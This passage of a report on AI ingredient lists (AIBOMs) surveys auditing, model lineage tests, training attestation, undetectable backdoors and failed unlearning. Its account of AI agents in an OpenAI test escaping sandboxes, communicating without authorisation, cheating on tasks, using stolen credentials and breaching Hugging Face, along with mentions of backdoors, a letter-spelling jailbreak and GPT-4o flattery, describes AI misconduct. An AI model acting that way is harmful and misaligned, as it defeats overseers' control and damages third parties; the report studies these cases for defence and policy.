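| Coverage | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | Chance of a problem after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.2% |
| 70% | 30 | 3.2% |
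| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

A search that finds nothing could reasonably change a decision to deploy a model if its coverage is 95%, but hardly should if its coverage is 30%. An auditor who thinks these two coverage levels are equally likely should, after such a search, put the probability that the model contains what the search was looking for at about 4%.

The formula assumes that the search never flags a safe model. If the search flags safe and dangerous models equally often, a clean result gives no information about whether a model is safe. This matters in practice for methods like the AuditBench investigator, which makes ten guesses about every model, including any with no hidden behaviour. Someone has to test the guesses before a search can count as clean.

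Several weak searches can provide stronger evidence together. If two searches each catch 30% of cases and miss cases independently, finding nothing with either would lower the chance that a behaviour is present from 10% to 5.2%. Some evidence suggests that tools can complement each other. In AuditBench, the investigator identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries and only 17 without them. It identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare more often without the summaries, in 60 runs compared with 37.

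### Why coverage is hard to estimate

Nobody has a list of all the problems a model might have, so researchers estimate coverage by planting problems and counting how many a search finds. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a program that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. For the auditor who started with a 10% estimate that the model had a problem, a clean result could lower that estimate to anywhere between about 0.7% and 6.7%.

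Even that range holds only if real problems resemble planted ones. The AuditBench results are a reason to doubt this, because the same tool found about 85% of behaviours learned from documents and 31% of those learned from example conversations. A tendency that arises by accident in ordinary training might be easier to find than either, or harder. Planted problems are still the best test available, and there is little reason to trust a tool that misses them.

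Anthropic developed the program for its assessment of Claude 4. The program found behaviours that the company then described in the model's system card, a published document about the model's tests and risks. One was the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a drift towards spiritual themes in some long conversations. These findings support using the program on real models, but they don't help to estimate its coverage, because the number of real behaviours it missed is unknown. They are also weak support for an inventory of features, because the program found the behaviours through conversation.

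A feature list can't be assumed to cover most of a model's features just because it reproduces the model's activations well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may behave differently.

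Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those rough figures, the list covers at most about 3% of the concepts. The missing features could be mostly trivial or include the ones an auditor most needs, so the list could cover a larger or smaller share of the model's problems.

Lindsey and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own method. They are optimistic about using it for future safety audits, but say that finding no problems with it today would justify only "a very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous.

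### Harmless parts in combination

Even with a complete list of a model's features, an auditor who checks them one at a time could miss problems that arise when features combine. The Log4Shell vulnerability came from combining two ordinary functions, logging and fetching data, and a model's features can interact in a similar way.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features produces the approximate size of the answer, and another produces its last digit, 5. The model combines them to get 95, and almost no single feature represents the full answer until the last layers. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

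The same thing can happen with a dangerous request. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a phrase whose initial letters spelled "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Features for separate pieces of the word each contributed to the answer independently. The model had no representation of the whole word that could have triggered a refusal before it wrote the word, and it began to comply, then stopped a sentence later. An auditor who reviewed these features one by one would have found nothing wrong.

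Checking combinations of features quickly becomes unmanageable. The 235 or so features active for one token form about 27,000 pairs, and a list of 30 million features has roughly 450 trillion, before counting groups of three or more. An auditor could shorten the list by ignoring pairs that are never active together, and would need to exclude them anyway, because Ameisen and colleagues found strong connections between such features that have no effect on the output. But the auditor would have to identify these pairs from a sample of text, and an unusual prompt may activate features together that were never active together in that sample.

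## Can a list be checked against the finished model?

Much of an AI ingredient list concerns facts simpler than the model's behaviour, such as which file the developer shipped and which earlier model it came from. Checking the file is quick and nearly conclusive. Checking the model's ancestry requires statistical analysis, and checking the training data usually requires the developer's cooperation. Reading a model's features is rarely enough to establish how it will behave, and nobody has a reliable way to check that the list includes every important behaviour.

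### Matching the file

A buyer who has the weights can compute their hash and compare it with the one on the list. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a standard method such as SHA-256, so a match is excellent evidence that the files are identical. The buyer still has to get the list from a source they trust, because someone who swaps the file could swap the hash too. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes also hashing the software container a model runs in and the results it produces, so that a reviewer could match a table of predictions to a particular model.

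A hash identifies a file, not the function the file computes. Suppose a network passes one number to four hidden neurons, which multiply it by 1, 3, −1 and 0.5 and replace any negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the results by 2, 1, 4 and −2 and adds the products. For an input of 2, the neurons give 2, 6, 0 and 1, and the output is 4 + 6 + 0 − 2 = 8. If an engineer swaps the first two neurons along with all their weights, the sum becomes 6 + 4 + 0 − 2, which is still 8.

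The same is true for every input and every order of the neurons. Four neurons have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so 24 files with 24 different hashes can hold the same function. A layer of a large language model has thousands of hidden neurons. Anyone who wants to disguise a copied model can therefore give it a new hash at almost no cost, without retraining it. (Rounding may change the last digits of some results, because the computer adds the same numbers in a different order.)

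A new hash also doesn't show what has changed. Saving the weights at lower precision, adjusting one weight by 0.001, and retraining the whole model on poisoned data all produce hashes that look equally unrelated to the old one.

### Testing whether two models are related

Developers' statements about what their models were derived from mostly go unchecked. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and the site does not verify the parents that developers do name. In July 2025 an anonymous group suggested that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' layers, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun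 it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a more rigorous test based on the order of the neurons. Fine-tuning adjusts each neuron without moving it, whereas two models that started from separate random weights would have similar neurons in the same positions only by chance. The test pairs the neurons in one model with the most similar ones in the other and checks whether the paired neurons are in the same positions. If two unrelated models had four neurons each, all 24 pairings would be equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match would be one in 24. With ten neurons, it would be one in 3.6 million. Real layers are far larger, and the test measures how closely the two orders agree rather than requiring a perfect match.

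The resulting probability is exact regardless of the training data, as long as the training procedure treats all positions alike. Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs. One of those models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and trained on at least 700 billion more tokens, over a third of the original amount. The test correctly found no sign of a relationship between two OLMo models trained on the same data from different starting weights.

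Shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues devised another. In most current language models, each of these neurons has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who reorders one set apparently has to reorder the other in the same way to keep the model working. The new test pairs one model's neurons with the other's, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It detected every related pair of models they tried, even after they retrained a whole layer from scratch. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in a smaller model. Its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs it behaved much like an exact test.

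A positive result shows that two models share ancestry, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third model. A buyer therefore needs release dates or other evidence to confirm a "derived from" entry on the list.

### Fingerprints and their errors

Other methods reduce each model to a compact fingerprint and compute a similarity score. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six of them on 56 models from seven families, treating any score of at least 0.5 as a sign of shared lineage:

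| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering doesn't affect | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations along chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How much each layer changes the activations | 100% | 100% |

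The researchers developed TrFP themselves, and the fixed threshold puts the three methods in the middle at a disadvantage. REEF gave related pairs an average score of 0.89 and unrelated pairs 0.73, so a higher threshold would have separated many of them, but not all. In another test, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher with a Qwen2.5 model, which the researchers count as unrelated, than with its own instruction-tuned version.

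Part of REEF's problem is statistical. When Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, the usual similarity measure gave 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven trained models with no known common ancestor had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 when the same architectures had random weights. Models that learn from similar data seem to develop similar activations, so this kind of similarity is weak evidence that one model descends from another.

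Later changes to a model affect the methods differently. These are the similarity scores between an original and its altered version, where a good method should stay high:

| Change | PCS | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.994 | Above 0.999 |
| Training it on 700 billion more tokens (Llemma) | 0.508 | 0.016 | Above 0.999 |
| Cutting it down to 1.3 billion weights | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.884 |
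| Reordering the parts of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.043 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The score of 0.508 in the Llemma row is strong evidence, because unrelated pairs averaged only 0.034 on PCS. Without that baseline, the raw score can mislead because it looks borderline. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how often chance would produce such a close match.

Tang and colleagues also let an attacker who knew their method train a model to evade it. The attacker could push the similarity close to −1, the lowest possible score, on their own test prompts, but it stayed above 0.5 on prompts the model's owner had kept secret. An auditor using TrFP would therefore need some private prompts as well as access to the model's activations.

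When a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders have to work from its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to a model, a set of possible parents and a set of control models, and counted how often each of the others chose the same next word as the model. They declared a candidate the parent only if it agreed with the model significantly more often than every other candidate and control. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the declared parents were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true relationships. Using more prompts found more relatives but also produced more false matches, because of similarities unrelated to descent. The models were small, with at most four billion weights, and the researchers did not test cases where developers tried to hide a model's origin.

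*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests that also need only a model's outputs. They are costly to run and rely on the original developer's record of the order in which it fed training text to its model. The developer could let outsiders repeat a test by releasing part of that record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint, for example by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret question. In tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning erased one earlier fingerprint of this kind, and merging the model with another quickly erased two. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that several earlier fingerprints degrade sharply after merging. Each paper proposes a replacement that survived much better in that paper's own tests.

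### Merged and distilled models

Merging combines the weights of several parent models, usually by some form of averaging, so the finished weights can show how much each parent contributed. If one weight is 1.0 in the first parent, 2.0 in the second and 1.4 in the merged model, the second parent's share is 40%. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares hundreds of thousands of weights at once and finds the shares that fit best. The creator of a model called Monarch-7B had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30% for its three parents, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

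The tool works only if the user names the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned 44% of the credit to a grandparent. Even for Monarch-7B, it did not report a merge, because two of the parents were too similar for a confident result.

For ordinary lineage, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong candidates. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%, and they are not independent because they reuse the same models. At that rate, a site with millions of models would produce many false matches.

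Comparing weights cannot show that one model was distilled from another, because the student may have started from weights unrelated to its teacher's. Zhu and colleagues define two such models as independent. A lineage entry that names a teacher is therefore harder to check than one that names a base model.

The student's behaviour can still reveal the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify the teacher from a set of candidates by using the student's original base model for comparison, so an accurate record of the base model helps to check the rest of the lineage. *Watermark Basins* (2026) studies teachers whose text carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Its method detected 96–100% of the students distilled from each of four teachers, at a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of other models.

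That false-alarm rate is tolerable when there is already a reason to suspect a model, but too high for screening a whole website. If 100 models out of 10,000 were students of the teacher, the method would find about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 495 others. Roughly five out of six flagged models would not be students, so screening at that scale would need a much stricter threshold.

### Checking the training itself

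A finished model does not contain a readable record of its training data, so confirming the dataset entries on a list requires observing the training or repeating some of it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud first treated this as a separate problem, which they called proof-of-training-data. In their scheme, the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier reruns some of the training between saved copies and checks that the resulting weights are very close to the next copy. Models also tend to memorize recent examples for a while, so the verifier can test whether each copy does unusually well on the data supposedly used just before it was saved.

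In experiments, these checks caught many kinds of cheating, including all the attacks known from earlier work on proving that a training run took place. But spot checks are much better at finding large deceptions than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 of them at random. If the developer secretly used other data in 100 stretches, the verifier has about an 88% chance of repeating at least one, but if the developer did so in only one stretch, the chance is 2%. Spot checks are therefore weak against poisoning, which may need only a small number of documents even in a large dataset. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which many companies keep secret.

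The alternative is an attestation, which is signed evidence that a stated process ran on stated inputs. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training service that produces such evidence automatically:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. The service does not let developers run their own code.
2. A worker program downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated software container.
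3. The worker records the settings, the software environment and the results.
4. It computes a hash of each input and output file and puts the hashes in a signed record of the run.
5. It writes an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format, links it to that record, and signs it too.
6. Anyone with the service's public key can then check the signatures and compare the hashes with the files.

Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds regardless of how long training lasted. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest run (13.5 seconds) and less than 0.2% for the longest (almost four minutes). These were small jobs on a single computer, and hashing takes longer for bigger files, so the figures are a poor guide to how long the process would take for a large language model.

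The restrictions are a bigger obstacle than the time. The prototype can train only certain models that classify things or predict numbers, and only in the TensorFlow software framework. Developers of large language models rely heavily on custom code, which the service would have to approve before it could certify the result. Buyers would also have to trust the service's operator, the login system, the isolation of the containers and the secrecy of the signing key. Anyone who stole the key could sign a false record that passed every check.

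Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three projects that use it. Atlas and Laminator run steps of a model's development inside a protected area of the processor, which can sign a statement about the code it ran. AICert ties the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights, using a security chip that records which software the computer loaded at startup. However, all three depend on particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas of processors.

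Training often involves several organisations, and one signed record can't cover steps that happened elsewhere. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose a chain of signed records that links datasets, training code, weights and the software that runs the finished model. If a flaw turned up in a library used for training, a program could follow the chain to every model trained with that library. They report no measurements and leave open how to withdraw signatures after someone finds a bad component. Because signing very large datasets may be impractical, they suggest signing a sample, which would leave changes to the rest of the data undetected.

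Comparing hashes reveals only changes made after signing, so Safronov and colleagues claim too much when they list the detection of poisoned data among TAIBOM's uses. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system, where a harmful dataset in a valid format passes every check.

Attestation can prove which data a developer used, but not what the model learned from it. Even a perfect attestation would not show that, of the two students trained on identical number sequences, only one developed a preference for cats.

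### Looking for behaviour that the list omits

A model could pass all these checks and still contain a backdoor that its list doesn't mention. Inspectors may be unable to find it even in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a program that approves loans. The backdoor lets anyone who knows the secret change the program's decision by slightly altering an application. They proved different results for two kinds of inspector:

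- An inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no feasible way to tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one, or to find a single input on which they differ. This holds for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist.
- An inspector who also has the weights and the training data still has no feasible way to tell them apart, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. In its main example, training leaves a random first layer unchanged and adjusts only the output. The proof also assumes that a mathematical problem used in modern cryptography is hard.

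Most cryptographers accept these assumptions, though nobody has proved them. "No feasible way" means the inspection would take an impossible amount of computing, not that the two models are identical.

The theorem shows that some backdoors can be undetectable, but not that most are, or that someone with the weights of an ordinary large language model would be unable to find one. It therefore justifies less pessimism about inspecting AI models than people often take from it. The proof also assumes that the company controls the training, whereas an attacker who can only slip documents into a dataset has much less influence over the weights. When the inspector has the weights, the company's method of hiding the backdoor depends on controlling the random numbers used in training. A trusted training service could therefore block this particular method by supplying those numbers itself, even though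 inspecting the finished model could not expose the backdoor.

Detectors have had some success against backdoors that researchers planted in language models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested linear probes on models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They built the probes from the models' activations on generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes almost perfectly separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't. But such a probe works only when the trigger is present, so it could raise an alarm while a model is in use but could not find an unknown trigger in the model's weights. Deliberately training the models to misbehave may also have made the behaviour unusually easy to recognise.

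Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers of five tokens, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 300 million years to try them all. A detector has to find clues that narrow the search, such as a partial trigger that slightly changes the model's answers.

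## What can a buyer or regulator do with the list when something goes wrong?

Some hidden problems come to light when a researcher reports a flaw, a court finds a dataset unlawful, or a user notices a model behaving badly. The buyer then has to find the affected systems and repair them. An AI ingredient list can help a lot in finding them, but how much it helps in repairing them depends on which component is at fault.

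### A flaw in the software that loads a model

PyTorch is a free library that many developers use to build and run neural networks. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434, in the function that reads weight files. Some of these files can contain program code as well as numbers, so the function has a safe setting meant to read only the numbers. The flaw let a malicious file run code even with this setting on. It affected every version up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

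A buyer can handle this in much the same way the hospital would have handled Log4Shell with a good SBOM. A program searches the lists for PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier, and an engineer installs the new version. The weights and their hash stay the same, so a short test is usually enough to confirm that the model still works.

The update doesn't undo an earlier attack, so the buyer also needs to know whether anyone loaded a malicious file before the flaw was fixed. A security team can use an AIBOM to find weight files from unfamiliar suppliers and check those first.

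This search works because someone gave the flaw an identifier and published the affected versions. Trail of Bits, a security firm, pointed out in *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, written in early 2024, that models and their data had no adequate equivalent. The proposed databases did not clearly define what counts as a vulnerability in an AI model. Without an agreed definition, a buyer with a complete list of models may have nothing to check it against.

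### A dataset that turns out to be unlawful

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images, included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Its publisher took the list offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The new version did not change the image generators that developers had already trained.

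If every developer kept an AIBOM, a regulator could search for LAION-5B and find the models trained on it. In practice, the search would miss many of them, because most models on Hugging Face list no dataset and fine-tuned ones often list only their fine-tuning data. The regulator would therefore have to find the base models trained on LAION-5B and then follow the lineage entries to the models derived from them. When a dataset is made of links, its hash identifies the links and not the images, so two developers with the same list may have downloaded different images because websites change.

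Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. An ingredient list makes such an order easier to enforce, because the regulator can name the models the order covers. But deletion is a drastic remedy for a large model with millions of users when the unlawful part of its data is tiny.

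Retraining without the bad data is the cleanest alternative, but it is very expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed reducing the cost by planning for it in advance. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. If someone later objects to a document, the developer retrains only the model that used it, at about a tenth of the cost. This makes each model a replaceable part, but each learns from less data, and developers of large language models don't generally train them this way.

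### Can a trained model forget?

Many researchers have tried to remove the influence of certain data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch, which they call unlearning. A common method trains the model a little further to reduce the loss

*L* = *L*(keep) − λ*L*(forget)

Here *L*(keep) is the loss on data the model should still handle well, *L*(forget) is the loss on the data to remove, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign means training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.

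Unlearning often leaves the unwanted knowledge in the weights and only makes it harder to reach. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to make a model run on smaller machines, the figure rose to 83%.

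The likely reason is that these methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase a slight change. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.55, and the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.2. Both values round to 0.6, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. A buyer who compresses a cleaned model could therefore undo the cleaning by accident.

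Further training can also bring the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that when they retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts.

The results for poisoned data are worse. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that existing methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of attack on image classifiers and language models, even when given the poisoned examples and a fairly large computing budget. In a real case, the developer may not have found all the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues showed in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) that even full retraining may fail unless the developer has identified most of the corrupted data.

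To remove an unwanted ability from a model, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first suppressed the ability, then added noise to the weights of a copy and trained that copy to imitate the suppressed model. On language and arithmetic tasks, the result resisted attempts to bring the ability back about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the compute that retraining would need, but it was tested on models much smaller than commercial ones.

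For now, a regulator should probably not accept a company's claim that it has "unlearned" something as proof of compliance. It could ask the company to test the model again after compression and after some further training, since both take little compute and have exposed failures.

### A base model that behaves badly

Suppose testers find that a popular base model gives dangerous advice when a prompt contains a certain phrase. People have fine-tuned, merged and compressed the model, and nobody has told most of the companies that use the resulting models.

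Many models can be involved. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the parent models that developers declared. Models in the same family tended to resemble each other, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were often more alike than either was to the parent. This suggests that a description of the parent may not describe its descendants well. The comparison used model descriptions and other metadata, so it doesn't show whether the models behave alike.

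The same study found that licences often became more permissive from parent model to child, sometimes against the parent's terms. A buyer who trusts the licence on a fine-tuned model could therefore break the licence of its base model without knowing. With lineage records, a lawyer can compare the two licences without running either model.

Family trees are also incomplete, since most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Developers trained some of these from scratch, but many others must have a parent that nobody declared. A missing link near the top of a tree hides every model below it, even if those models declare their own parents correctly. The statistical tests for shared ancestry could fill some of these gaps, at least where the weights are public.

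Friedman and Leiserson call lineage critical for tracing newly discovered risks and inherited characteristics. That seems right for finding which models to check, but descent from a faulty model shows only that a model might have the same problem. A compressed copy very probably does, since it computes nearly the same function as the original. Fine-tuning may remove a behaviour, leave it unchanged or hide it. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that backdoors they had planted in language models could survive later safety training, so a buyer shouldn't assume that further training has solved the problem.

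The buyer or regulator therefore has to test the descendants, and the list can reduce the work. For example, an auditor with a list of 1,000 descendants could pick 60 at random and try the phrase on each. If 5% had inherited the behaviour, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A clean result would be good evidence that fewer than 50 of the models were affected, as long as the test reliably detects the behaviour. It would not clear any particular model outside the sample. The auditor could do better by testing compressed copies, fine-tuned models and merged models separately, using the lineage entries to help sort them.

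Repairing a model usually means replacing all of it. A buyer can switch to a corrected base model, but a developer who fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one and test the result again. By contrast, developers can fix a program that contains a faulty version of Log4j by updating that library.

### Hosted models and agents

Many buyers have no weights to replace because they pay to use a model on the developer's servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a customer's list that said "GPT-4o" would have been accurate but would not have shown which version had answered a particular question.

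The episode also shows an advantage of hosting. OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone at once, while the publisher of a downloadable model can't reach the copies that other people already have. Customers of a hosted model can ask for a fixed version, notice of changes, and a record of which version answered each request, which would help them more than a longer description of the model.

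Trail of Bits named hosted prediction services as something an AIBOM tool would miss. When a product is built on such a service, another company may also control the data collection and training, so the product's maker can't fill in those entries without help.

With agents, even the list of components may be unknown until the work is over. An agent built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, can use services that the developer didn't choose individually. A list can record which tools the agent is allowed to use, but the buyer needs a log to find out which ones it used.

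Friedman and Leiserson accept this limit, and say that methods for managing supply-chain risks that arise during operation are too new to require of everyone. But their sample contract wording asks suppliers to keep an inventory of tools, services and sources of retrieved data, as well as models and datasets. That would be enough to find every agent that had access to a compromised service, but not to tell which of them had called it.

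### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The fullest account is OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards and run the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to have no direct internet access.

The agents had access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied them with software packages. They used it as a message board and found flaws in it, unknown to JFrog, that let them reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. Agents then ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and copied four private code repositories.

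Two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to agents cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting each other's goals. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Training also contributed. The model that drove most of the attack had been rewarded in some earlier tasks for probing its surroundings in ways nobody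 intended, and such probing became more frequent during one of its training runs.

An ingredient list for that model could have been accurate and still given no warning of this. The G7 list has an entry for training methods, and "reinforcement learning" would have been correct whether or not some training tasks rewarded cheating. The surrounding system also mattered, since OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt.

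### Would a list have sped up the response?

Before these reports appeared, Dana Simberkoff, chief risk officer at the software company AvePoint, argued in a commentary for SC Media (2026) that the breach showed the need for AI SBOMs. When an AI system behaves unexpectedly, she wrote, a security team has to trace the models, tools, permissions, data sources and hosted services involved. She wants companies to keep a list of all of these and update it whenever something important changes. Her list would be broader than the G7's, especially in its coverage of permissions, but she doesn't claim that it would have prevented the attack.

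Her claim about speed can now be compared with what actually took time:

| Stage | What happened | Would a list have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | OpenAI staff saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in May. After an alert on 27 June, staff on call advised that the test need not stop. | No. People had the information but did not see what it meant. |
| The escape | Agents used flaws in Artifactory that nobody had reported. | No. OpenAI knew it ran Artifactory, but not that it had these flaws. |
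| Analysis at Hugging Face | Commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. | No. |
| Linking the two cases | On 20 July the companies matched stolen credentials, a server name and an outside account. | Probably not. |
| Shutting down related models | OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July, but found and stopped another version on 29 July. | Probably yes. |

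The list would not have helped Hugging Face identify the attacker, because a company's inventory covers only its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model powered the agents. Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

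The last row is the best evidence for Simberkoff's view. On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped derivative models, which it first had to identify. If a company with complete access to its own records overlooked a version for six days, an outside buyer with a family of models from several suppliers would probably do worse. A reliable lineage record might have helped OpenAI find the overlooked version sooner, although the report does not explain why it was missed.

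Lists would also have been valuable if the agents had altered a popular model. Thousands of companies would have needed to know whether they had downloaded the bad copy, and those with an AIBOM could have compared hashes within minutes. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean.

Other measures address the causes more directly. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is a little generous, because the company improved the system with knowledge of the breach. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar precautions, including isolating anything that runs code, giving each program as few permissions as possible,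 and using credentials that expire quickly.

The agents also assembled their tools as they went. In one case they wrote a web page into a very long web address, had a public screenshot service open it, and read stolen data from the screenshot. They also launched attacks from a customer's program on Modal, a cloud platform. No list written before the test would have included these services. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

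### What to require first

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to move gradually towards requiring AIBOMs. First, contracts would oblige suppliers to know what is in their products, answer questions about it, and record what they don't know. Meanwhile, companies, researchers and officials would agree on a minimum list. Their sample law allows 540 days to agree on the list and another 180 to write it into procurement rules. They worry that if governments require lists before there is an agreed format, each customer will ask for something different.

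Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge a weakness in the first step. Because the supplier would keep its inventory private, customers would mostly have to take its word that the records exist. They think contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would reduce this risk. They also say that AIBOMs "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve customer supply chain security", and that the benefit comes from being able to respond quickly to new information.

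The G7 agencies hold much the same view of what a list can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, they call an AI list by itself "not sufficient" and say companies should connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Friedman disagrees with them about the contents, some of which he considers too open-ended, though he told the magazine he liked much of the document.

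Trail of Bits supports the idea of an AIBOM but thinks a static list misses too much to serve as a security audit. It says such a list would not show, for example, whether an attacker controlled the order in which a model received its training data. Trail of Bits would combine the list with data cleaning, checks for anomalies, and verification of the settings used to train and run the model.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. An earlier METR report documented 44 such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that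 data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

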